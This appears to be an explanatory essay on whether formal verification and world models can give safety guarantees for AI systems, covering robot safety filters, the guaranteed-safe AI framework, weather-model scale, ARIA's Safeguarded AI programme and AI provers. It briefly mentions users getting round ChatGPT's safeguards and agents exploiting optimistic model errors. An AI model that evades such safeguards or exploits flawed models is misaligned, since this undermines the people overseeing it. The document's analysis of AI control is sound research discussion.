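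The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives an accurate solution. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It classified 0.3% of all states as safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were safe. Its actions avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where avoidance was possible. A similar method given the true state succeeded from 246.

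The robot arm then had to lift an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor controller spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a different table covering, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the model represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags but could not predict how they would move. They acknowledge that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

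Later work tries to detect such errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, in a situation unlike its training data, predicted that the robot would jump from a failure to a safe state. Its filter therefore treats latent states as unsafe when an ensemble of predictors disagrees strongly about them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the next observation, uses the recent errors to build a set of plausible latent states, and takes the lowest V in that set. Both approaches make the filter more cautious, but neither proves that V is correct.

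### From the latent state to the world

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains that even if a perfect solver proved a latent state safe, the proof would carry over to the physical system only with two safety margins. The first, from work by Lutkus and colleagues, is proportional to the largest error in the predicted latent dynamics. The second accounts for different physical states that have the same latent state. For example, if the latent state is the same whether an obstacle is 3 metres or 0.5 metres away, a certificate based on the 3-metre case needs a margin of 2.5 metres. If the obstacle could also be touching the robot, that latent state cannot be certified. Calculating either margin requires the true physical state, which a robot with only camera images does not have.

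Developers can get a statistical guarantee by scoring recorded unsafe actions that were not used in training, then setting the filter's threshold so that it accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ. This takes at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions, which is 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999,999 for one in a million. The guarantee applies to the real system but, like other guarantees from samples, holds only if the distribution of unsafe actions stays the same. It also covers only one action at a time, and keeping the robot safe after the filter rejects an action requires a reliable backup controller.

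The bound holds even for a poor latent representation, but the filter then refuses more safe actions. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task. A separate encoder trained only on those labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Encoders trained for prediction can discard details that matter for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe.

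Planning can also take a robot away from the data that support its guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) notes that current estimates of the error between a learned model and its environment are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored state space. In its example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appear in the training data.

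## How far are verified models from a world model for open-ended AI action?

The delivery robot's model missed the forklifts even though it covered only a warehouse, and guaranteed-safe AI would need models of much larger parts of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI and others examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

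### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the quadrotor benchmark, the equations of motion are the world model, the required height of 0.94 to 1.06 metres is the specification, and CORA is the verifier.

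A verifier needs a world model to check outcomes, such as whether anyone who follows a chatbot's advice gets hurt. Without one, it can only check how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that the chatbot never prints a password. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. How much the model must cover depends on the specification. Proving that a drone stays below 100 metres requires modelling little more than the drone and the wind, but proving that an AI won't harm people requires modelling far more of the world.

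They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0 has no explicit model.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like the latent model behind the robot arm's safety filter.
- Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
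- Level 4 models come with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high for a benchmark like the car in traffic, whose equations ignore tyre slip and cover modelling errors with a fixed range of disturbances. An engineer can test that range against measurements, but this does not prove from physical laws that the range is correct.

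Specifications range from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The benchmarks use Level 3 specifications, which are hand-written rules for limited properties. Verifiers range from Level 0 to Level 10, and strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has covered so far. A Level 9 verifier produces a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero counts as such a bound. Flowpipe tools are designed to reach Level 9 and often do on small models, apart from rounding errors and bugs.

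The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each of its outputs instead of the network that produced them, but the verification must still include the world model.

### A shop run by an AI agent

An agent's action is open-ended when nobody has fixed its tasks and situations in advance. Suppose an AI agent runs a small online shop that sells kitchen equipment. It writes the shop's software, orders goods from suppliers and persuades customers to buy. The owner wants a proof that nothing the agent does will lead to serious harm. The world model would have to represent at least:

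- the agent's code, the systems it runs on, and any other programs it contacts
- stock, prices, deliveries, and what buyers might do with the products
- what customers and suppliers believe and want, whom they talk to, and how they respond to messages
- competitors, hackers, regulators and other AI agents, who adapt to what the agent does

The owner also has to define "serious harm". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a formal definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world.

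### How large are models of parts of the world?

Weather models give a sense of scale. They describe one part of the world, physicists know most of the equations, and forecasters check the predictions every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the main global models, which has a grid spacing of 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels, and produces 50 forecasts at a time for up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF slides, 2025). ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, counts 6,599,680 grid columns at this spacing. With 137 levels, that makes about 904 million values for a single quantity, such as temperature.

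In *The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS)*, Wedi also multiplies by the number of quantities the model predicts from one time step to the next to get the model's full size. The ocean adds more variables. In May, ECMWF (2026) introduced an upgrade that links the ocean and atmosphere more closely when the system estimates their current state.

These numbers depend on the model's grid and are not properties of the atmosphere itself. A grid spacing of about 4 kilometres raises the count for one quantity to 3.6 billion. The layout of the grid also affects the count. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) compares a latitude-longitude grid, which crowds points together near the poles, with one that spaces them more evenly. At similar resolution, the first has 1,038,240 points and the second 542,080.

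Learned weather models use far fewer values. *Searth Transformer* (2026) describes YanTian, which takes in 69 quantities on a grid of 180 by 360 points and predicts their values six hours ahead. Its input and output each contain 4,471,200 values.

Power grids need smaller models. A grid with 1,000 generators, modeled in as much detail as the competition's 14-bus grid, would have 3,000 state variables. CORA already handles linear models of that size, but not nonlinear ones.

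### The comparison

The verified examples in this table come from Althoff and colleagues, Geretti and colleagues and Sasaki and colleagues:

| Model | Verified? | State variables | Uncertain dimensions | Dynamics | Switching | Time horizon | Trusted equations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat3D | yes | 125,000 | 1 | linear | none | 40 | yes |
| Random linear system | yes | 5,000 | 5,000, plus five inputs | linear | none | bounded | invented for the test |
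| Powertrain | yes | 51 | 1 | linear in each mode | at a gap between parts | 2 s | yes |
| 14-bus power grid | yes | 15, plus 27 algebraic | 15 | nonlinear | at known times | 5 s | yes |
| Quadrotor with neural controller | yes | 12 | 6 | nonlinear | none | 5 s | yes |
| Laub-Loomis enzymes | yes | 7 | 7 | nonlinear | none | 20 | simplified |
| YanTian weather model | no | 4.5 million | up to 4.5 million | neural network | none | repeated 6-hour steps | no, learned from data |
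| ECMWF weather model | no | 904 million per quantity | up to as many | nonlinear, chaotic | thresholds, such as freezing | 15 days | mostly |
| World of the shop agent | no such model | unknown, changes | unknown | partly unknown | at any time | months or years | not for people |

The ECMWF model and Heat3D both store values of physical quantities at points in space, so their sizes can be compared to estimate storage. For a single quantity, the ECMWF model has about 7,200 times as many values. If every value were uncertain in both models, the memory needed to store a zonotope would grow with the square of that ratio, from 125 gigabytes for Heat3D to 6.5 exabytes for the ECMWF model. Neighbouring values are correlated, so the number of uncertain dimensions is probably smaller.

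Even the learned weather model is very large for a nonlinear model. A degree-two polynomial in 4.5 million uncertain values can have about 10 trillion terms. With one polynomial per output, storing the coefficients would take about 360 exabytes.

For nonlinear systems, the running time of verification depends more on the form of the equations and the size of the sets than on the number of variables, so other ratios are of little use for estimating it. The ECMWF model has 60 million times as many values per quantity as the power grid has differential equations, but verifying it would not necessarily take 60 million times as long.

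For an agent, the number of decisions is also a better basis for comparison than the time horizon, which is misleading because the brake benchmark fits 1,001 jumps into a tenth of a second. The longest neural-network benchmark, CartPole, has 500 control steps. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes about 10,000 in a week, or 20 times as many. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, that is 95% for 500 steps but about 37% for 10,000. To reach 99% over 10,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

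### What more computing power could fix

Some of these gaps are due to size. Most of the equations for a weather model already exist, and each grid cell interacts directly with only part of the state. More memory, faster processors and better algorithms would help. PIRK's largest traffic model already has more variables than the 4-kilometre weather model uses for one quantity. But the boxes PIRK computes may be much larger than the true reachable set, and in weather, chaos makes the true set spread too.

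Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by sampling. ECMWF's 50 forecasts show a range of possible weather but do not enclose all of it. Suppose a storm misses a city in all 50. Even if the forecasts were random draws from the correct distribution, the sampling formula used for neural reachable sets would show, with 99.9% confidence, only that the storm has less than a 13% chance of hitting the city.

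Weather models also have gaps in their equations, because clouds and rain involve processes smaller than a grid cell, which the model has to approximate. ECMWF's 2026 upgrade included improvements to known problems with forecasting sudden, heavy local rain. Without a bound on such errors, a proof about the model could not establish anything certain about the weather.

### People have no agreed equations

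The equation behind Heat3D comes from a law that physicists have tested for two centuries, but no comparable equation predicts whether a customer will believe a message. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour listed, much as the beam benchmark treats its varying load.

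Human behaviour, unlike the load, has no known limits. If the shop's model allows customers to do anything physically possible, one of them may attack someone with a kitchen knife, so no one can prove that selling knives is harmless. If the model excludes attacks, the proof depends on an assumption about people that mathematics cannot justify. The difficulty is deciding which behaviours to include, and a faster verifier does not help with that.

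### Software and new actors

Software has exact rules, but they are not differential equations. Flowpipe methods work because nearby states usually move in similar ways, at least for a short time. In a program, however, changing one bit can change everything that follows. Software verifiers therefore use logic to analyze the code itself, which requires access to the code.

The shop agent's software will contact programs whose code the verifier does not have. In the LessWrong discussion of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay criticising guaranteed-safe AI, one commenter gives the example of an old database server on the internet, where a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system that the agent's software might affect, including undiscovered flaws. The commenter considers this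 much easier than the same problem in biology, because people can at least simulate software exactly.

If an agent writes programs, the world model must also include a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can then decide reachability in every case, just as none can for hybrid automata that can simulate a computer. The verifier could reject any program it cannot prove safe, but this would limit what the agent can do.

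A hybrid automaton also has a fixed list of variables and modes. The shop agent may hire a contractor, open a bank account or publish a program that strangers copy and change. Each of these adds something the original model had no variables for. A modeller can reserve variables for, say, 1,000 future suppliers, because suppliers are a known type. But the modeller cannot in practice list all future programs, because even a one-kilobyte program has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions.

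Delgrange writes that methods for verifying agents while they learn often assume fully known dynamics or an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so a world model would have to remain valid as the AI changes the world.

### Planning can exploit errors in the model

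Wang and colleagues note that when an agent chooses actions by comparing predicted outcomes, it can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent compares 10,000 plans and its model wrongly rates ten harmful ones as excellent. The model is right about 99.9% of the plans, but the agent may well choose one of the ten. The model therefore needs an error bound that holds for every plan the agent might consider.

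### Can physics supply the missing equations?

A Level 4 model would derive its predictions from physical laws. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in the LessWrong discussion that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers base their models on these laws.

Another commenter replies that there is no general way to derive larger-scale behaviour from the basic laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and rely on measurements and generous safety margins. Even a participant who agrees with Omohundro about the laws estimates that direct calculations from the theory of quarks can handle only about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus has 16.

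The two sides partly agree, because the laws can be complete without being usable in a proof. A Level 4 model needs a proven link at every step from particles to the things in the specification. For the shop, those things include people's decisions, and nobody has proven links from particles to decisions.

### The critics' case

Dickson argues that "mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world". For example, engineers used PropCheck to verify that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software was free of certain kinds of internal flaws, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars use formal methods on the cars'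 onboard models but do not supply proofs that the cars will never crash.

Dickson's second argument concerns complexity. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI hope to prove that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything dangerous. A complete proof would have to determine which sequences are harmful, whether as viruses or as insertions into human cells. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does is to simulate years of its effects in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. If the computation grew in proportion to cells and time, simulating a whole body for one year would take almost 10¹⁸ times as much, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one.

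This argument is strongest for specifications that cover every kind of harm. An over-approximation doesn't have to predict exactly what a virus does, so a coarser model might be enough for a narrower property. But someone would still have to show that the coarser model includes every harmful effect.

Even a perfect simulator would need data on the initial state of the system it simulates. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Dickson considers the lack of such data one of the hardest problems. In 2024, Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. This figure is the size of the data, not the number of state variables, and a map of a preserved brain does not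 record the activity of a living one.

For persuasion, it is not even clear what to measure. Someone might post a chatbot's answer online, quote it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller cannot know in advance whose mind the model should include. The harm is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Dickson's last objection applies even if the model is right. A proof about a DNA synthesis machine describes its design, and a buyer has no simple way to check that the machine delivered has no defects or hidden changes. A user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot check at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which AI companies might refuse.

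Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. But many individual cases may still be easy. Verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues mention, yet tools solve thousands of such problems each year.

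Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, criticises the framework more directly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Networks with only a few billion parameters are already far too large for verifiers, and adding a world model just shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality, parts of which nobody understands, such as the function of much human RNA. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers examined specific threats directly.

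The same objection applies to every proof in the competitions, including those about Heat3D's coarser grids. But an engineer can check the heat model by refining the grid, comparing the results and measuring the block's temperature. The shop's owner has no finer model of human society to use for comparison, and nobody can safely test some of the harms that the proof should exclude.

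## Could abstraction, narrower tasks or AI provers close the gap?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI do not expect anyone to model human society in full. A verifier could use a coarser model, check an AI system with a narrower job, or look only a few seconds ahead. AI could also find proofs that people and current tools cannot.

### A model with only the necessary detail

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model need not be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI system works. But leaving out detail is safe only if the abstraction is sound, meaning that the coarse model allows a matching step for every step the detailed model can take. In their notation, the detailed model has states X and dynamics f, the coarse model has states A and dynamics g, and a relation a links each detailed state to coarse ones. The condition, which we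 read from left to right, is

f∘a ⪯ a∘g.

The condition requires that whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another, the coarse model can move from the coarse description of the first state to that of the second.

For example, suppose the thermostat's heater breaks and stays off. A coarse model tracks only whether the room is in the upper band (20 to 22 degrees), in the lower band (18 to 20) or colder, and it updates once an hour. In that hour, a room at 22 degrees cools to 20.86 and a room at 20 cools to 19.05. To cover both cases, the model must allow a room in the upper band either to stay there or to drop to the lower band.

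The sound version also allows the room to stay in the upper band forever, although under the real equation it always leaves within two hours. The coarse model is therefore enough to prove that the room never gets warmer than 22 degrees, but not that it is below 20 after two hours.

A soundness proof relates two mathematical models, but it doesn't show that the equation describes an actual room. If the sun heats the room to 24 degrees, the equation and the abstraction are both wrong, although the proof that links them is still correct. Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious answer is to start from the laws of physics and require in the specification that the system never enters conditions where current theories are unreliable. This would leave little doubt about the detailed model, but nobody has yet proved the links from a model of particles to a model of people.

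The shop's owner would instead have to start with a coarse description, such as "each customer buys, complains or leaves", and assume that it covers everything relevant that customers do. Sales records can support this assumption but cannot prove it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could cause a disaster through a long, complicated plan must be able to predict the plan's effects, so accurate enough world models must be possible. This is weaker support for verification than it seems, because a planner needs only one plan that will probably work, and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to bound the outcomes of every plan the AI might choose. They add that every method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so does not make them more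 likely to be true.

They also suggest combining strong models of a system's sensors with weaker models of people. The guarantee is about as reliable as the least reliable model it depends on. If the sensor model fails once in a billion cases and a model of customers fails once in a hundred, the guarantee can fail about once in a hundred.

### Guarantees for a single domain

A power-grid controller is a better candidate for proof than a shop agent, because engineers know most of the grid's equations and can state the limits on voltage and frequency. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposes that a general AI system produce a narrow controller for one grid and a proof that the controller keeps quantities such as voltage and frequency within their limits. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion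 a year balancing supply and demand, and operators keep wide safety margins because they do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout.

The guarantee would hold only while the grid behaves as the model assumes. Dalrymple criticises ordinary testing for missing rare combinations, such as a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds cut renewable supply. A verifier can cover every combination in the model, but someone still has to decide what the model includes, for instance whether a cyberattack can disable three substations or thirty. Scale is also a problem, since CORA's proof for the 14-bus grid covers only a single fault at a known time and the next five seconds.

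Narrowing a task can reduce risk even without a proof. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it can only drive. A committee including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted the document, a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed.

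However, narrow systems do not replace an agent that people want to use for many tasks. In Dalrymple's plan, the AI that writes the grid controller is itself general, so it would have to work inside a secure facility.

### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple developed this plan as director of the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing a power grid or optimising clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop quantitative guarantees for such uses.

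In November 2025, ARIA stopped an £18 million competition to fund machine-learning research for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the skills the money was meant to develop. The programme moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

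A second change followed in 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, while letting the first-round projects finish. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI before developers made dangerous models openly available, and concluded that AI had advanced too fast for that. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, gives another reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026: early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

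The results on physical systems are preparatory so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes another project, which aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford lists two outputs from 2026, a learning method for coordinating such devices and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency, but no safety certificate.

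ARIA changed course because AI was progressing quickly, not because a proof had failed, so the change is not evidence that grid controllers cannot be verified. But the change leaves the original idea largely untested on physical systems, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity avoids much of the modelling problem because software has exact rules. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier US military research programme that used verified components such as seL4, a microkernel that forms the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The attacks tested the software's security, not whether the helicopter would fly safely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from code on Android devices to software that contains AI agents. A verified container could guarantee that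 an agent opens no network connection without permission, but not that the messages it is allowed to send are harmless.

The programme also funds 22 theory projects, which ARIA says are developing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models that soundly over-approximate many kinds of application. Ammann wants these languages to handle infinite-dimensional states, random events and uncertainty with no known probabilities. Such a language would make models easier to combine and check, but it would not supply the facts about grids or customers. For epidemics, climate and whole economies, Ammann's goal is auditable models rather than certified autonomous control, and these models may be checked for consistency instead of correctness.

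### Checking a few seconds ahead

A verifier can also work while the system is running, by repeatedly measuring the current state and checking the planned action over a short horizon. Each check then starts from a small initial set, without the spread that built up since the last measurement. In the Lorenz system, an uncertainty of 10⁻³ typically grows to size 1 in under 8 time units. If sensors restore it to 10⁻³ after every time unit, it reaches only about 0.0025 before the next measurement.

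A car can pass a short check, covering say the next half-second, and still be unable to avoid a crash after that, so the verifier also checks a fallback. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and checks its plan every half-second. Before each half-second, the verifier must show that the car can complete it and then brake to a stop without a collision. That covers 5 metres of driving and 10 of braking, which take 2.5 seconds. If the next check fails or takes too long, the car brakes, which the previous check has already shown to be safe. The car can therefore stay safe indefinitely, although no check looks more than 2.5 seconds ahead.

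Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) implemented this idea in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. Their program checks the planned path against everything that other road users could do without breaking traffic rules, and keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready. In critical situations recorded in real city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored all other road users. The program guarantees that the car does not cause an accident, but the car can still be in one if another driver breaks the rules. The method relies on traffic law for a list of allowed behaviours, and the shop's owner has no such list for customers.

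The approach depends on having a fallback that is safe at every moment:

| Action | Possible fallback | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a city | brake to a stop | usually |
| Docking a spacecraft | stop the engines and drift | if the drifting spacecraft misses its target |
| Controlling a power grid | switch to a simpler controller | if it can keep supply and demand balanced |
| Ordering stock | cancel the order | until the supplier ships it |
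| Persuading a customer | send a correction | if the customer reads and believes it |
| Publishing a program | withdraw it | until someone copies it |

Switching off is not a safe fallback for a power grid. Dalrymple notes that the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal caused at least eight deaths. The right fallback can also depend on the situation. In one of Dalrymple's examples, engineers bar an AI system from shutting down power plants when demand is high, and this rule then prevents a necessary emergency shutdown.

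The agent can wait or ask a person before it sends a message or publishes a program, but the action may be impossible to undo afterwards. Looking a few seconds ahead does not help, because the check would have to cover the whole period in which harm could occur, which may be months.

Run-time monitoring can also test the model itself by comparing its predictions with new measurements, and both Ammann and Dalrymple include this in their plans. A mismatch shows that the model is wrong, but detecting it helps only if there is still time to use the fallback.

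### AI that finds proofs

AI can now find proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

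AI could help verification because checking a certificate is often much easier than finding one. Ammann therefore wants AI to do the searching while people trust only a small checker. For a sum-of-squares certificate of degree 4 in 100 variables, a standard solver would need about 170 terabytes for just one of the matrices it uses to search for the certificate's matrix, Q. If an AI system supplied Q, which takes up about 100 megabytes, a checker would only have to compare 4.6 million coefficients and confirm that Q has no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue test takes roughly 50 billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in seconds, although a check in exact arithmetic would take longer.

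AI has already found some proofs about dynamical systems, such as the one for the nuclear plant's cooling system that had taken an expert three days. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained neural networks to propose Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory and so show that a system settles down. The networks outperformed existing solvers on polynomial systems and found new Lyapunov functions for some non-polynomial ones.

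Better search by AI could remove several of the obstacles in earlier sections. HHLPy's developers had no suitable invariant for most of the 38 nonlinear models they could not prove, and AI might find some of those invariants. AI could also propose contracts for the parts of a large system, or a smaller model with a useful error bound. It could reduce over-approximation error by designing better algorithms, or just by choosing the splits and step sizes that developers now tune by hand.

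AI provers cannot remove the true spread of trajectories. In a chaotic system like Lorenz's, they can at best replace a long forecast with a weaker property that holds for every trajectory, such as staying inside a ball. Some computations also have no shortcut. For example, VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant.

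A prover also cannot correct a wrong model, and a stronger prover can make some modelling mistakes more dangerous. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, so if a large world model contains a hidden contradiction, an AI prover that finds it can "prove" that every plan is safe. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also interested in tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

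AI could make some systems easier to verify by turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. To show the limits of this approach, *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises faces the way they recognise their mother's.

### World models that agents learn and verify

*The Singapore Consensus* lists world models with formal guarantees as one of several research directions for AI that is safe by design, along with verified programs and systems built from verified parts. But it says current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

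Learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping many possible models, weighted by how well they explain the data. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so they hope to approximate it. Even the exact calculation would give no weight to a model outside the set being considered.

Delgrange proposes that agents build their models as they work and keep estimating how far to trust them. One starting point is safe policy improvement, in which an agent keeps every model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This works on small problems with fixed data, but it needs a lot of data and does not yet scale. In the warehouse example, the verifier would mark the rarely used shortcut as uncertified, even though the model predicts no collisions there.

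For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small world model as a program. A model checker then checks all of the program's possible behaviours against the specification and returns any counterexample so that the language model can make corrections. If a corridor is blocked, for instance, the language model revises the task and the program, and the checker tests them again. This is a research agenda, not a working system, and Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, repeated checking may be slow, and errors may build up.

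The checker also compares the program with the specification, not with the warehouse itself, so a program that omits the forklifts can pass. The agent discovers the omission only by acting and collecting new data. That may be acceptable for a slow robot that can stop, but not when the first mistake could be the disaster the proof was meant to rule out.
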